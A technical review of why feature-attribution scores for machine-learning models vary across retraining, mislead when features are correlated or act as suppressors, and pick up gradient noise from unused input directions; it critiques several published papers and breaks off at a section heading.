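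These stability figures are a poor measure of movement within correlated groups. Stability would still be 0.990 if every run put the ten groups in the right order but randomly shuffled the five features within each group. All the methods score lower than that, so features must also have moved between groups. The spread of scores within a group is more informative. At correlation 0.9, the standard deviation of these scores was 23% of their mean for the best single model, 26% for the very large one and about 18% for both averages. Without correlation, all four figures were between 15% and 17%.

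The very large model is also a poor test of whether long sequences of trees cause instability, because some of its instability may come from fitting the data badly. Its typical prediction error at correlation 0.9 was 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the best tuned model, and it was the least stable model even when the features were uncorrelated.

The differences were larger on real data. The Breast Cancer data set describes cell nuclei with 30 features, and 21 pairs of these features have correlations above 0.9, because radius, perimeter and area largely measure the same thing. Only the training varied in these experiments.

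| Data set | Best single model | Seed averaging | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer, 30 features | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors, 81 features | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing, 8 features | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The 0.376 figure reflects tuning as well as retraining, since each repetition searched for the best settings again. Choosing from 200 candidates instead of 30 lowered it to 0.339, because many settings predict about equally well and the top-scoring ones keep changing. An analyst who keeps the settings fixed would probably see less instability. On the superconductor data, averaging the most accurate models without selecting for variety gave 0.976, slightly better than DASH. The improvement on the housing data was not statistically significant.

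A stable average can still credit the wrong feature. In another simulation, the target depended only on x1, but x2 had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. DASH gave x2 8.9% of the credit, while the best single model gave it 6.8%. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH gave x2 17.3%.

### The impossibility proof

In a companion preprint, the same researchers argue that some instability is unavoidable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, define three properties of a feature ranking:

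- Faithful: whenever a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair.

A ranking of features cannot be complete, stable and faithful if, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model scores j above k and another scores k above j. A complete ranking must choose an order, say j above k. Stability requires the same order for the second model, but faithfulness to that model requires k above j.

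The proof is valid but does not need completeness. Faithfulness requires ranking j above k for the first model and k above j for the second, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both. Under these definitions, an analyst cannot keep both faithfulness and stability by giving up completeness, although the paper describes the choice as "pick two". Keeping both is possible only if a faithful ranking is one that never contradicts the model, which would allow ties. Caraker and colleagues switch to this weaker definition when they evaluate DASH, and count a reported tie as fully faithful.

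The proof does not use correlation either. If two independent features have equal effects, chance differences between training samples can also reverse their importance ranking. The assumption also does not require the two models to predict equally well, though a separate theorem shows that they can. If swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, swapping their roles in any model produces another model with the same expected error and the two features' scores exchanged.

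Higher correlation makes the reversals larger. In a linear model fitted by least squares to n rows with noise variance σ², the difference between the estimated weights of two features with correlation r has variance 2σ²/(n·(1 − r)). At r = 0.9 this is ten times the variance for independent features, but it still shrinks to zero as n grows. If the true weights are equal, their estimated order may keep flipping at large n, but only between scores such as 0.501 and 0.499. The paper's statement that the problem persists with infinite data is therefore wrong for this model, because the two estimated weights would then be equal and neither order would contradict the scores.

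Conditional Shapley values make the reversals smaller but do not remove them. For the linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2 with both inputs equal to 1, the gap between the two scores is w1 − w2 with marginal values and (1 − r)·(w1 − w2) with conditional values, where r is the correlation between the inputs. With weights 0.6 and 0.4 and a correlation of 0.9, the marginal scores are 0.6 and 0.4, and the conditional scores are 0.51 and 0.49. If retraining swaps the weights, both rankings flip. Caraker and colleagues are right that switching to conditional values does not guarantee a stable order, but an analyst who looks at the conditional scores would see a near-tie. Their experiments on this point used a mode of the SHAP software that, as they acknowledge, does not compute true conditional values.

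Features with clearly different effects can keep a stable order even when they are strongly correlated, but the paper gives conflicting figures for how different the effects must be. At correlation 0.9, with weights that differ by 0.2, one table shows a flip rate of 48% and another shows 0%.

### How unevenly models split the credit

Caraker and colleagues also derive a formula for how much more credit a boosted model gives the first feature it chooses than the others in its correlated group. They assume that a feature's score is proportional to the number of splits that use it, and that in a model with T trees, the first feature gets T/(2 − r²) splits and each other feature in the group gets (1 − r²)·T/(2 − r²), where r is the correlation. The ratio is therefore 1/(1 − r²), or 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9.

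This ratio follows from the assumed split counts. The paper justifies those counts by noting that once x1 is known, only 1 − r² of the variance of x2 is left. That reasoning conflicts with the worked example in the first-mover paper, where x1's advantage is 1/r², which shrinks as correlation grows. The researchers checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Lean can confirm that the ratio follows from the assumptions, but it can't confirm that boosted trees satisfy those assumptions.

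When they trained boosted models with 100 trees on simulated data, the measured ratios at high correlation were much lower than the formula predicts:

| Ratio of splits | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with 1 level | 1.28 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees with 3 levels | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees with 6 levels | 1.65 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees with 10 levels | 2.23 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

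They therefore correct the formula, because a single split of a normally distributed feature captures at most 2/π, or 64%, of its variance. The ratio becomes 1/(1 − 0.64·r²), which gives 2.1 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the measured 1.99 for trees with one level. The corrected ratio never exceeds 2.75, whereas the original grows without limit. The correction fits deeper trees less well. With ten levels, the measured ratio is already 2.23 at a correlation of 0.3, so most of the imbalance there has little to do with correlation.

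The paper claims that the lasso's ratio is infinite at any correlation above zero, because the lasso keeps one feature from each group and drops the rest. This can happen with exact copies or small samples, but not in general. For example, if the target is x1 + x2 and the correlation r is less than 1, then with unlimited data and a moderate penalty L, the lasso gives each feature a weight of 1 − L/(2·(1 + r)), so the ratio is 1.

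For random forests, the paper argues informally that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, because the trees do not depend on one another's residuals. This requires each tree to be equally likely to favour either feature. But all the trees in a forest are trained on the same data set, so a chance advantage for x1 there can make most of them favour x1. The paper does not test its predictions for the lasso or for forests. In the first-mover experiments, Caraker and colleagues found that random forests had a stability of 0.978 at correlation 0.9, as high as that of the averaged boosted models, but predicted much less accurately.

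### How often rankings flip in real data

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models with different seeds on each of 77 public data sets. They called a data set unstable if it had at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 whose order of importance differed from the majority order in more than 10% of the models (at least 3 of the 20). By this definition, 52 data sets (68%) were unstable.

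A data set counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of features, so data sets with many features are more likely to count. The share of unstable data sets was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among larger ones. The survey did not test whether the most important feature changed, although the paper's introduction describes the result that way. The unstable pair might be two features that hardly matter.

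The researchers consider 68% a conservative estimate, because 20 models can miss a pair whose true rate is just above the threshold. But chance can also make stable pairs count as unstable. They calculate that a pair whose order reverses in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of counting as unstable. In a data set with 30 such pairs that varied independently, the chance that at least one would count as unstable is about 90%. The survey therefore shows that some reordering is common, but not how often it would change a user's conclusions.

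Correlated features seem more likely to swap order when their importance is similar. In the Breast Cancer data, worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98 and average absolute scores of 0.94 and 0.90, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their importance differs more, and their order flipped only 2% of the time. In a set of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. High correlation alone is therefore a poor warning sign, and an analyst has to retrain the model a few times to see which orders hold.

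Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five models and reporting a tie if the average difference between two scores is less than 1.96 standard errors. A tie under this rule may only mean that too few models were trained. If the true difference is 0.15 times its standard deviation across models, as they estimate for worst perimeter and worst area, the average difference is expected to be 0.75 standard errors with 25 models and 3 with 400. For this pair, averaging 10 models left the flip rate at 45%, and averaging 25 lowered it to 30%. The paper also reports a flip rate of zero for averages of 50, but this is probably an artefact, because there were only 50 models to average.

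### Retraining and the explanation method

Scores can also change without retraining. Hwang and colleagues found that two runs of a SHAP estimator gave entirely different top reasons for the same refusal. They call the general problem explanation multiplicity, and they separate variation due to training from variation due to the explanation method. They also show that the choice of stability measure matters, because the top features can change places even when the scores barely change in size.

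Caraker and colleagues similarly separated the effect of retraining from noise in the SHAP estimate, using neural networks trained on the Breast Cancer data. When they kept one network and repeated the estimate with different background samples of 50 rows, 11% of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. Samples of 200 rows reduced this to 4%. Across 20 networks trained from different random starting weights, 87% of pairs had a flip rate above 10%. Retraining was the larger source of variation here, but these rankings were averaged over many rows, and estimates for a single row can be much noisier.

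When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and features, all 50 of their boosted models ranked the features identically. This made the ranking reproducible but no less arbitrary, since training on different 80% samples of the data, with the seed fixed, still reversed the order of many pairs of features.

### Explaining one deployed model

Whether stability across models matters depends on what the explanation is for, as does the choice of value function. A scientist studying a disease should not rely on a ranking that changes with the random seed. For an applicant who was refused a loan, though, the other models the lender might have trained are irrelevant.

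Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five income features correlated at 0.7. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43% would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. DASH gave each applicant one stable reason by averaging across models. But if the deployed model relies on salary and ignores bonuses, an average that credits both misdescribes the decision, just as scores of 3 and 3 misdescribe a thermometer model with weights (1, 0).

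The same distinction applies to the claim by Caraker and colleagues that a fairness audit of a single model is a coin toss. Two models trained with different seeds may really differ in how much they use a proxy for a sensitive feature, and an auditor can correctly report a different result for each. The audit becomes unreliable only if someone applies its conclusion to the next version of the model. Caraker and colleagues recommend DASH as an offline check and suggest recording its ranking alongside that of the deployed model. The lender can then see which parts of the explanation are likely to stay the same after retraining.

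### A different impossibility theorem

Keeping one fixed model removes the retraining problem, but its scores may still not answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a result about a single trained model that does not involve correlation between features. They call a method complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline (the Shapley axioms call this efficiency). They call it linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, so *The Attribution Impossibility* is wrong to describe the theorem as a proof that no method can have both.

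A user might use the scores to infer how the model behaves near an input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. The theorem shows that for sufficiently flexible models, including typical neural networks, no rule based only on complete and linear scores is guaranteed to do this better than random guessing.

A feature can have the same attribution score in two models even when a small increase in it raises one model's output and lowers the other's. Suppose each model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The functions x and 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete attribution method gives the feature a score of 1 in each. But at the input, the first function has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of −1.

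Bilodeau and colleagues rule out a worst-case guarantee, one that would hold for every model in the class. A user who knows that the model is linear can still tell from the scores which way it slopes. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and testing it by running the model on many changed inputs. Averaging scores over retrained models would not help, because if each model gets a score of 1 whichever way it slopes, the average is also 1.

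## Credit given to inputs unrelated to the target

A feature can get a large attribution score even when it carries no information about the target by itself. This happens with a suppressor, a feature that improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose a thermometer's reading x1 is the true temperature z plus an electrical disturbance e, and a second instrument records only the disturbance:

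x1 = z + e

x2 = e

Suppose a model predicts a temperature z from two inputs, x1 = z + e and x2 = e, where z and e are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Because x2 is independent of z, it can't help predict the temperature on its own. The best linear prediction from x1 alone is x1/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. But x1 − x2 equals z exactly, so the best model gives x2 a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight of x1.

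A suppressor is therefore the reverse of a copy, because it is uninformative alone but useful alongside another feature. It also differs from an irrelevant feature, whose weight is near zero given enough data. The weight of −1 on x2 isn't arbitrary, unlike the −2 in the thermometer model (3, −2). The correlation between x1 and x2 is only 0.71, so there is no unused direction. This makes (1, −1) the only weights that predict perfectly, and retraining on plenty of data would reproduce them. Whether x2 deserves credit therefore depends on how the score is defined.

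| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Permutation | 4 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out with retraining | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley share of the reduction in squared error | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0 |

Local Shapley values also credit x2. The marginal scores for x1 and x2 are x1 and −x2, respectively. If z and e are normally distributed, the conditional scores are 3·x1/4 − x2/2 and x1/4 − x2/2. On a day when x1 is 2 and the disturbance is zero, x2 has a marginal score of 0 but a conditional score of 0.5, because learning that there was no disturbance raises the estimated temperature from 1 to 2.

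### Activation patterns

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe it as a switch from a backward model to a forward one. A backward model estimates the signal from the measurements, so its weights have to cancel noise. A forward model describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. Its coefficients form the activation pattern, which for a model with one output is

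a = Σ·w / (variance of the output)

Here w is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one feature and the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. In the example, x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. The covariance with the output is therefore 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1 for x1 and 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0 for x2. The output has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0).

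Activation patterns also avoid splitting credit arbitrarily between duplicate inputs. For two thermometers that always agree, every perfect model has the pattern (1, 1), whether its weights are (1, 0) or (3, −2). But the pattern can credit a feature that the model ignores. For the model f = x1, where x2 has correlation r with x1 and both have variance 1, the pattern is (1, r).

The suppressor, x2, gets a score of exactly zero only if the model cancels the disturbance completely. If the model uses x1 alone and predicts x1/2, its output contains some of the disturbance and is therefore correlated with x2. The pattern is (2, 1), which gives x2 half the score of x1 even though the model doesn't use it. With a ridge penalty of L = 0.1, x2 gets about 8% of the score of x1. Replacing the model's output with the target would give x2 a score of zero in both cases, but the scores would then describe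 only the data.

### Which methods credit a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores from many attribution methods for a similar two-class problem. The target z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, x1 is z plus noise with standard deviation s1, and x2 is noise with standard deviation s2. If the two noises have correlation c, the best classifier is linear, with weights in the ratio

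1 : −c·s1/s2

The suppressor therefore gets a non-zero weight whenever c isn't zero. It also gets credit from permutation importance, partial dependence plots, Integrated Gradients, LIME, and both marginal and conditional Shapley values. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would flip the decision, and here it changes x2 as well as x1.

Several methods give the suppressor zero:

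- Activation patterns.
- PatternAttribution, which extends activation patterns to neural networks.
- M-plots, which show the average output among cases with a given value of one feature.
- FIRM, which measures how much that average varies.
- A Shapley method that multiplies each weight in the full model by the feature's correlation with the target.

The methods that give x2 zero measure how it relates to the output or target by itself. Conditional Shapley values give it credit because they also include what x2 adds once x1 is known, which is where a suppressor helps. Wilming and colleagues explain the zeros by the methods' explicit use of the correlations in the data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because conditional Shapley values use those correlations too.

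They also warn that a suppressor can look more important than the informative feature, x1. With c = −0.8, s1² = 1 and s2² = 0.15, the suppressor's weight is about twice that of x1. But this reversal comes from the scale of the features. Rescaling both to variance 1 reduces the ratio of the weights to 0.57. In this two-feature problem, the rescaled ratio is |c|·s1/√(1 + s1²), which is always below 1.

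With more features, a suppressor can outrank some of the informative ones. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested this on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images. The class signal appeared in the two left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class in the two upper corners. The upper right corner therefore held no class signal, but a model could use it to remove the distractor from the upper left. Correlated noise covered the whole image. The experiment used 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. At the highest strength, the linear classifiers were almost perfectly accurate.

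The benchmark used AUROC to measure how well each method's scores separated pixels with signal from pixels without it. At the highest signal strength, activation patterns, FIRM and two neural-network versions of the pattern method came close to a perfect 1. SHAP did moderately well, even with an option to account for correlation, while LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6. Permutation importance gave the distractor-only corner much more credit than the signal-only corner. When the signal appeared only where it overlapped the distractor, the methods that credited suppressors did even worse.

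These results show that many methods can't be trusted to find pixels associated with the class. They are weaker evidence that activation patterns explain models better, because the benchmark counts pixels as correct if they are associated with the class, which is nearly what activation patterns measure. For single images, the neural-network versions also produced maps that closely matched their average maps but barely resembled the images. Haufe co-authored both these studies and the later work on non-linear models, so independent tests would be useful.

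### Non-linear models

In a non-linear model, a suppressor's influence can vary from one input to another. Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with two independent signals, s1 and s2, and a disturbance d:

x1 = s1 + d

x2 = s2 − d

x3 = d

The target is 1 if s1 and s2 have the same sign and −1 otherwise. A model can recover the signals as x1 − x3 and x2 + x3 and use the sign of their product. The gradient of the product is (s2, s1, s1 − s2). For an input with s1 = 1 and s2 = −1, the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor x3 gets the largest score.

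Their method, PatternLocal, applies the activation-pattern idea near a single input:

1. Fit a linear model to the original model's predictions near the input, as LIME does.
2. Take real training examples and give the most weight to those nearest the input.
3. Compute the weighted covariance between each feature and the linear model's output.
4. Divide by the weighted variance of that output, plus a penalty that stabilises the result.

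The calculated score for x3 is then exactly zero. However, the calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, so it holds only when the neighbourhood is very wide. Within a small neighbourhood, the features no longer show their usual correlation, and the method returns scores proportional to the original weights.

In the linear thermometer example, if z and e are normally distributed and the weights around the input follow a bell curve of width h, the suppressor's score is −1/(1 + h²) times the score of x1. This factor is −0.1 for h = 3, −0.5 for h = 1 and −0.8 for h = 0.5. A wider neighbourhood therefore removes more of the suppressor's credit but makes the explanation less local.

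In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built a larger benchmark to test methods on non-linear problems. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In the linear task, the class determines which shape appears, at a fixed position. In the XOR task, both shapes always appear, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match in brightness. In a third task the shapes move and rotate, and in a fourth they are multiplied with the background instead of added to it. Smoothing the noise correlates neighbouring pixels, so background pixels can act as suppressors for pixels in the shapes.

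Across 16 attribution methods, smoothed backgrounds usually led to worse explanations than unsmoothed noise. Credit outside the shapes increased most clearly in the moving-shape task, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because the shapes made up 37.5% of the mixture with smoothed noise and 57.5% with unsmoothed noise. The XOR task used the same proportion for both kinds of noise. The networks based on activation patterns did well on the linear task and best on the XOR task, but worse when the shapes moved.

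On smoothed backgrounds, an edge detector that ignored the model outperformed nearly all the attribution methods in the XOR and moving-shape tasks, partly because sharp shapes stand out against a smooth background. The detector would draw the same map for an untrained network, so a high score on this benchmark doesn't prove that an explanation describes the model.

Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal did much better than the other methods on the XOR and moving-shape tasks, except that edge detectors matched or beat it on moving shapes with smoothed backgrounds. They also tested it on brain scans with artificial lesions, using a neural network that was over 90% accurate. Lower values are better in both columns, and the first measures how far the credit would have to move to match the lesions:

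| Method | Distance of credit from lesions | Share of credit outside lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 93.3% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 95.6% |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% |

PatternLocal beat only LIME here, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods. It did have the smallest distance when the comparison included only regions with scores above 0.9. The researchers chose its settings by comparing explanations with the known correct answers, which an analyst with real data doesn't have. They tuned LIME the same way, but PatternLocal had more settings to adjust, and the gradient method had none.

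### Is the credit a mistake?

Wilming and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. Any credit for a suppressor, which has no such association, is then a false positive. They give the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. An accurate model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees a high score for sex might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease, or might distrust a good model because they know it doesn't.

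The opposing view is that the score is correct because the model does use the feature. Two patients with the same marker level can get different diagnoses because of their sex, and an auditor would want to know this. An activation pattern that gives sex a score of zero would hide the model's dependence on sex.

The same problem arises when maintaining the thermometer system. If the disturbance recorder fails and always reads zero, the prediction becomes x1 and the squared error rises from 0 to 1, twice the error of the best model built without x2. An engineer therefore needs to know that the model depends on the recorder.

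Wilming and colleagues accept that measuring a feature's influence can help with debugging, but they argue that studying the model without its data is insufficient because x1 and x2 are correlated and can't vary independently in real cases. The model still uses x2 despite the correlation, but their argument is a good reason to report the correlation along with the score.

Requiring an association with the target also fails as a general definition of importance. In the XOR task, each shape is equally likely to be bright or dark in either class, so no single pixel is associated with the class, and the rule would exclude every pixel in both shapes. Clark and colleagues count these pixels as important because they contain the shapes that determine the class, but incorrectly describe this criterion as equivalent to the association rule. In the example with x1, x2 and x3, no feature is associated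 with the target on its own, so the rule can't separate the suppressor from the features that carry the signals.

A tiny change in the data can also change which inputs the rule counts as important. If the second instrument picks up a little of the temperature, so that x2 = e + 0.1·z, x2 is associated with the target and may count as important. The perfect model still uses x2 to cancel noise, with weights of 1.11 on x1 and −1.11 on x2. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors are unlikely to be completely unrelated to the target, and that the correct score is then unclear.

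The right measure depends on the purpose, as with the choice between Shapley values. Association with the target suits a scientist looking for signs of a disease, while the model's dependence on each input suits an auditor or engineer. Association is a poor guide to which features to keep, because x2 has no association with the target, yet dropping it would raise the error from 0 to 0.5 even after retraining. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that both kinds of method select, but this would hide the model's dependence on x2. Reporting the two measures separately is more informative, since a weight of −1 and an association of zero together show that x2 is a suppressor.

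## Gradients along input directions the data never use

A suppressor receives attribution because the model learned to use it. A neural network can also respond to input changes that never occurred in training, and gradient methods include that response in their attributions.

The gradient of a model at an input is the list of its slopes, one for each feature. For an image classifier, analysts usually display the sizes of these slopes as a picture, called a saliency map. Besides Integrated Gradients, which averages the slopes between a baseline and the input, two common methods build on the gradient:

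- Input × Gradient multiplies each slope by the feature's value.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients at the noisy copies.

A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so averaging them changes nothing. The gradient of the thermometer model (3, −2) is

(3, −2) = (0.5, 0.5) + 2.5·(1, −1).

Only the first part affects predictions on real days, but the unused part is five times as long. If the readings are measured from their average, Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients with an average day as the baseline, and marginal Shapley values all give the same scores. The scores still add up to the correct total because the two readings are equal, so the unused part's contributions cancel. They cancel whenever the input and the baseline both lie in the data subspace, so checking that the scores add up can't reveal the problem.

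### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues prove that training leaves a large gradient of this kind in a simple neural network. The network has d inputs and m hidden neurons:

N(x) = u1·max(0, w1·x) + … + um·max(0, wm·x)

Each wi is a list of d weights, and neuron i is active if wi·x is at least zero. The initial weights in wi are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each output weight ui is 1/√m or −1/√m at random, and training changes only the wi. The data lie in a flat subspace that leaves l of the d directions unused. If k neurons are active at an input in this subspace, the part of the gradient along the unused directions has a length of at least

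√(k·l/(2·m·d))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−l/16). The proof has four steps:

1. Rotate the axes so that every example has zeros in its last l coordinates. The initial weights have the same distribution in every direction, so the rotation doesn't affect the result.
2. Gradient descent changes each wi by a weighted sum of training examples. These sums also have zeros in the last l coordinates, so the weights there keep their initial values.
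3. The gradient of N is the sum of ui·wi over the active neurons. Each of its last l coordinates is therefore a sum of k independent normal terms with variance 1/(m·d). The input has zeros in these coordinates, so the weights there have no influence on which neurons are active.
4. The squared length of this part is k·l/(m·d) on average. A sum of l squared normal values falls below half its average with probability at most e^(−l/16), which gives the bound.

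If half the neurons are active and l/d is 0.93, the bound is √(0.5·0.93/2) = 0.48 and the typical length is 0.68. The value 0.93 comes from treating all but the 216 leading principal components of CIFAR-10 as unused. The other 2,856 directions still contain 5% of the variance, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Training would change the weights along them, though probably slowly.

*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) compares the bound of 0.48 with the slope expected along the data. Two typical inputs are about √d apart, and their outputs differ by an amount of order 1. The average slope along the line joining them is therefore about 1/√d, or 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072). The bound is about 27 times larger.

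That comparison is between a typical path through the data and the steepest unused direction. In a random unused direction, the slope would be only about 0.013. The total is large because there are thousands of these small random slopes. In a saliency map they appear as faint noise over the whole image, which can obscure the part that affects real predictions.

Averaging gradients helps little in this network. Multiplying an input by a positive number leaves the same neurons active, so Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores as Input × Gradient. SmoothGrad weights each neuron by how often it is active among the noisy copies. Even with so much noise that every neuron is active half the time, the typical length of the unused part falls by only 29%, from √(0.5·l/d) to √(0.25·l/d).

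The noise is a real property of the trained network, because moving an input along its direction would change the output. But it is misleading if the map is read as a record of what the network learned from the data, because this part of the gradient comes from the network's random initial weights.

Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small step off the data subspace can reverse the network's decision, and that the same step can do this for many inputs. This theorem requires l to be at least 32·(m − 1)·log(m²·d), which allows at most eight hidden neurons with the CIFAR-10 figures. The gradient theorem has no such restriction, but both theorems assume a flat subspace and a single hidden layer.

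### Comparing separately trained networks

If the unused part of the gradient comes from the initial weights, it should be unrelated between networks with different initial weights. Melamed and Caruana prove this for the same kind of network. They measure agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The unused parts of two networks' gradients are independent random vectors with l dimensions, so their similarity is typically about 1/√l, or 0.02 in the CIFAR-10 example. The paper claims that the probability of exceeding a fixed multiple of 1/√l is exponentially small. This is too strong, because independent vectors exceed 3/√l about 0.3% of the time however large l is, but the similarity is still close to 0 when l is large.

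They use this result to explain a classifier that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier reads up to 500 words and represents each word as 64 numbers, which makes 32,000 input dimensions. About 4,000 principal components contain 95% of the variance, and 6,000 contain practically all of it. The other 26,000 directions are practically unused, but some of them are unused because short reviews are padded to 500 words, not because of the text itself.

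Their method looks for words whose gradients lie mostly along the data:

1. Train several more networks on the same data from different initial weights.
2. Compute each network's gradient for every word, which is a list of 64 numbers.
3. Discard words for which the original classifier's gradient is unusually long, since the theory predicts long gradients off the data.
4. Rank the remaining words by how closely the original classifier's gradient agrees in direction with those of the other networks, and keep the top ten.

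In one negative review, the words with the largest gradients were neutral, while this method picked out phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". In a malicious script, it picked out the commands that download, decode and run hidden code. The evidence is mainly examples like these, which look sensible to a reader but may not show what the classifier relied on.

The method's design also calls for caution. The third step removes any word that rightly has a strong effect on the classifier. The fourth measures agreement rather than influence, so a word with a tiny effect can rank first if all the networks respond to it in the same direction. Chance agreement is also higher for single words than one might expect from the theorem, because the average absolute similarity of two random 64-number vectors is about 0.1. A word that only the deployed classifier relies on will rank low, as it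 would in an average over retrained models.

### How much of a map follows the data

For images, researchers can measure the unused part of an attribution more directly. The set of realistic images is probably curved, so the directions that lead to other realistic images change from one image to the next. At any given image, these directions form the tangent space. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that an attribution is more structured and explanatory the more it lies in this space. They compute

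fraction in tangent space = length of the part in the tangent space / length of the whole attribution.

The fraction is 1 for the thermometer model (0.5, 0.5), 0.71 for (1, 0) and 0.20 for (3, −2). Even random noise has a fraction of about √(k/d), where k is now the dimension of the data manifold.

Measuring this requires knowing the manifold, so Bordt and colleagues generated their own images. They used handwritten digits to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them. Its decoder then produced each new 32-by-32-pixel digit from ten numbers. The decoder's derivatives give the exact tangent space at every image. With k = 10 and d = 1,024, the random baseline is 0.1.

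For a classifier with over 99% test accuracy, the fraction of the attribution's length that lay in the tangent space averaged 0.31 for the plain gradient and 0.40 for Input × Gradient. Both are well above chance, but they correspond to only about 10% and 16% of the squared length. The higher fraction for Input × Gradient may come partly from the image and not the network, because multiplying by the input sets the score of every black pixel to zero.

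Across six data sets, the plain gradient was the method least aligned with the data's tangent spaces overall. Input × Gradient was the most aligned on the small digits and CIFAR-10, and SmoothGrad was the most aligned on handwritten letters, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. For all data sets except the digits, the tangent spaces were estimates from reconstructed images.

To test the effect of dimension, Bordt and colleagues enlarged the digits from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels by interpolation. The manifold still had ten dimensions, but the random baseline fell to 0.012, and the fraction fell for every method. This fits the idea that redundant pixels add noise to gradients. However, they also used a much deeper classifier for the large images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding pixels.

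They then asked people to compare pairs of maps without telling them what the maps were:

| Comparison | Average fractions in tangent space | Choices for each |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient or Input × Gradient (which highlights the object better?) | 0.27, 0.43 | 36, 217 |
| Part outside or inside the tangent space (which is more structured?) | 0, 1 | 0, 580 |
| Two random attributions for one digit (which is more structured?) | 0.32, 0.38 | 143, 315 |

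The unanimous result in the middle row is the least informative, because any vector in the tangent space combines ten smooth changes to a digit and so looks structured whatever the classifier does. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that even a random vector from this space looks structured. They therefore treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and require a separate check that the map depends on the model.

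They also prove that a highly accurate classifier's gradients need not align with the data. In a simplified version of their example, the data lie along the four edges of a square, except for a small gap in the middle of the top and bottom edges. The class depends on whether a point is left or right of the centre. The best classifier uses only the horizontal coordinate, so its gradient is horizontal everywhere, which is along the top and bottom edges but at right angles to the left and right ones. The full construction works in any number of dimensions above one. Its classifier makes no errors, although its gradient is orthogonal to the tangent space for almost half the data.

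This example also counts against the claim that alignment is necessary. On the left edge, the gradient lies entirely along the horizontal coordinate, which determines the class. Its fraction in the tangent space is zero only because that coordinate is constant along this edge, though it varies across the data set, unlike the difference between two thermometers that always agree. A low fraction can therefore mean either that a map is full of leftover noise or that the important feature is constant among similar examples.

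Projecting a gradient onto the tangent space removes the noise without retraining, but the result describes only how the model responds to realistic changes. For the model with weights (3, −2), projection gives (0.5, 0.5). This is correct for ordinary weather, but it doesn't show that a one-degree fault in the second thermometer would move the prediction by two degrees.

### Gradients in larger images

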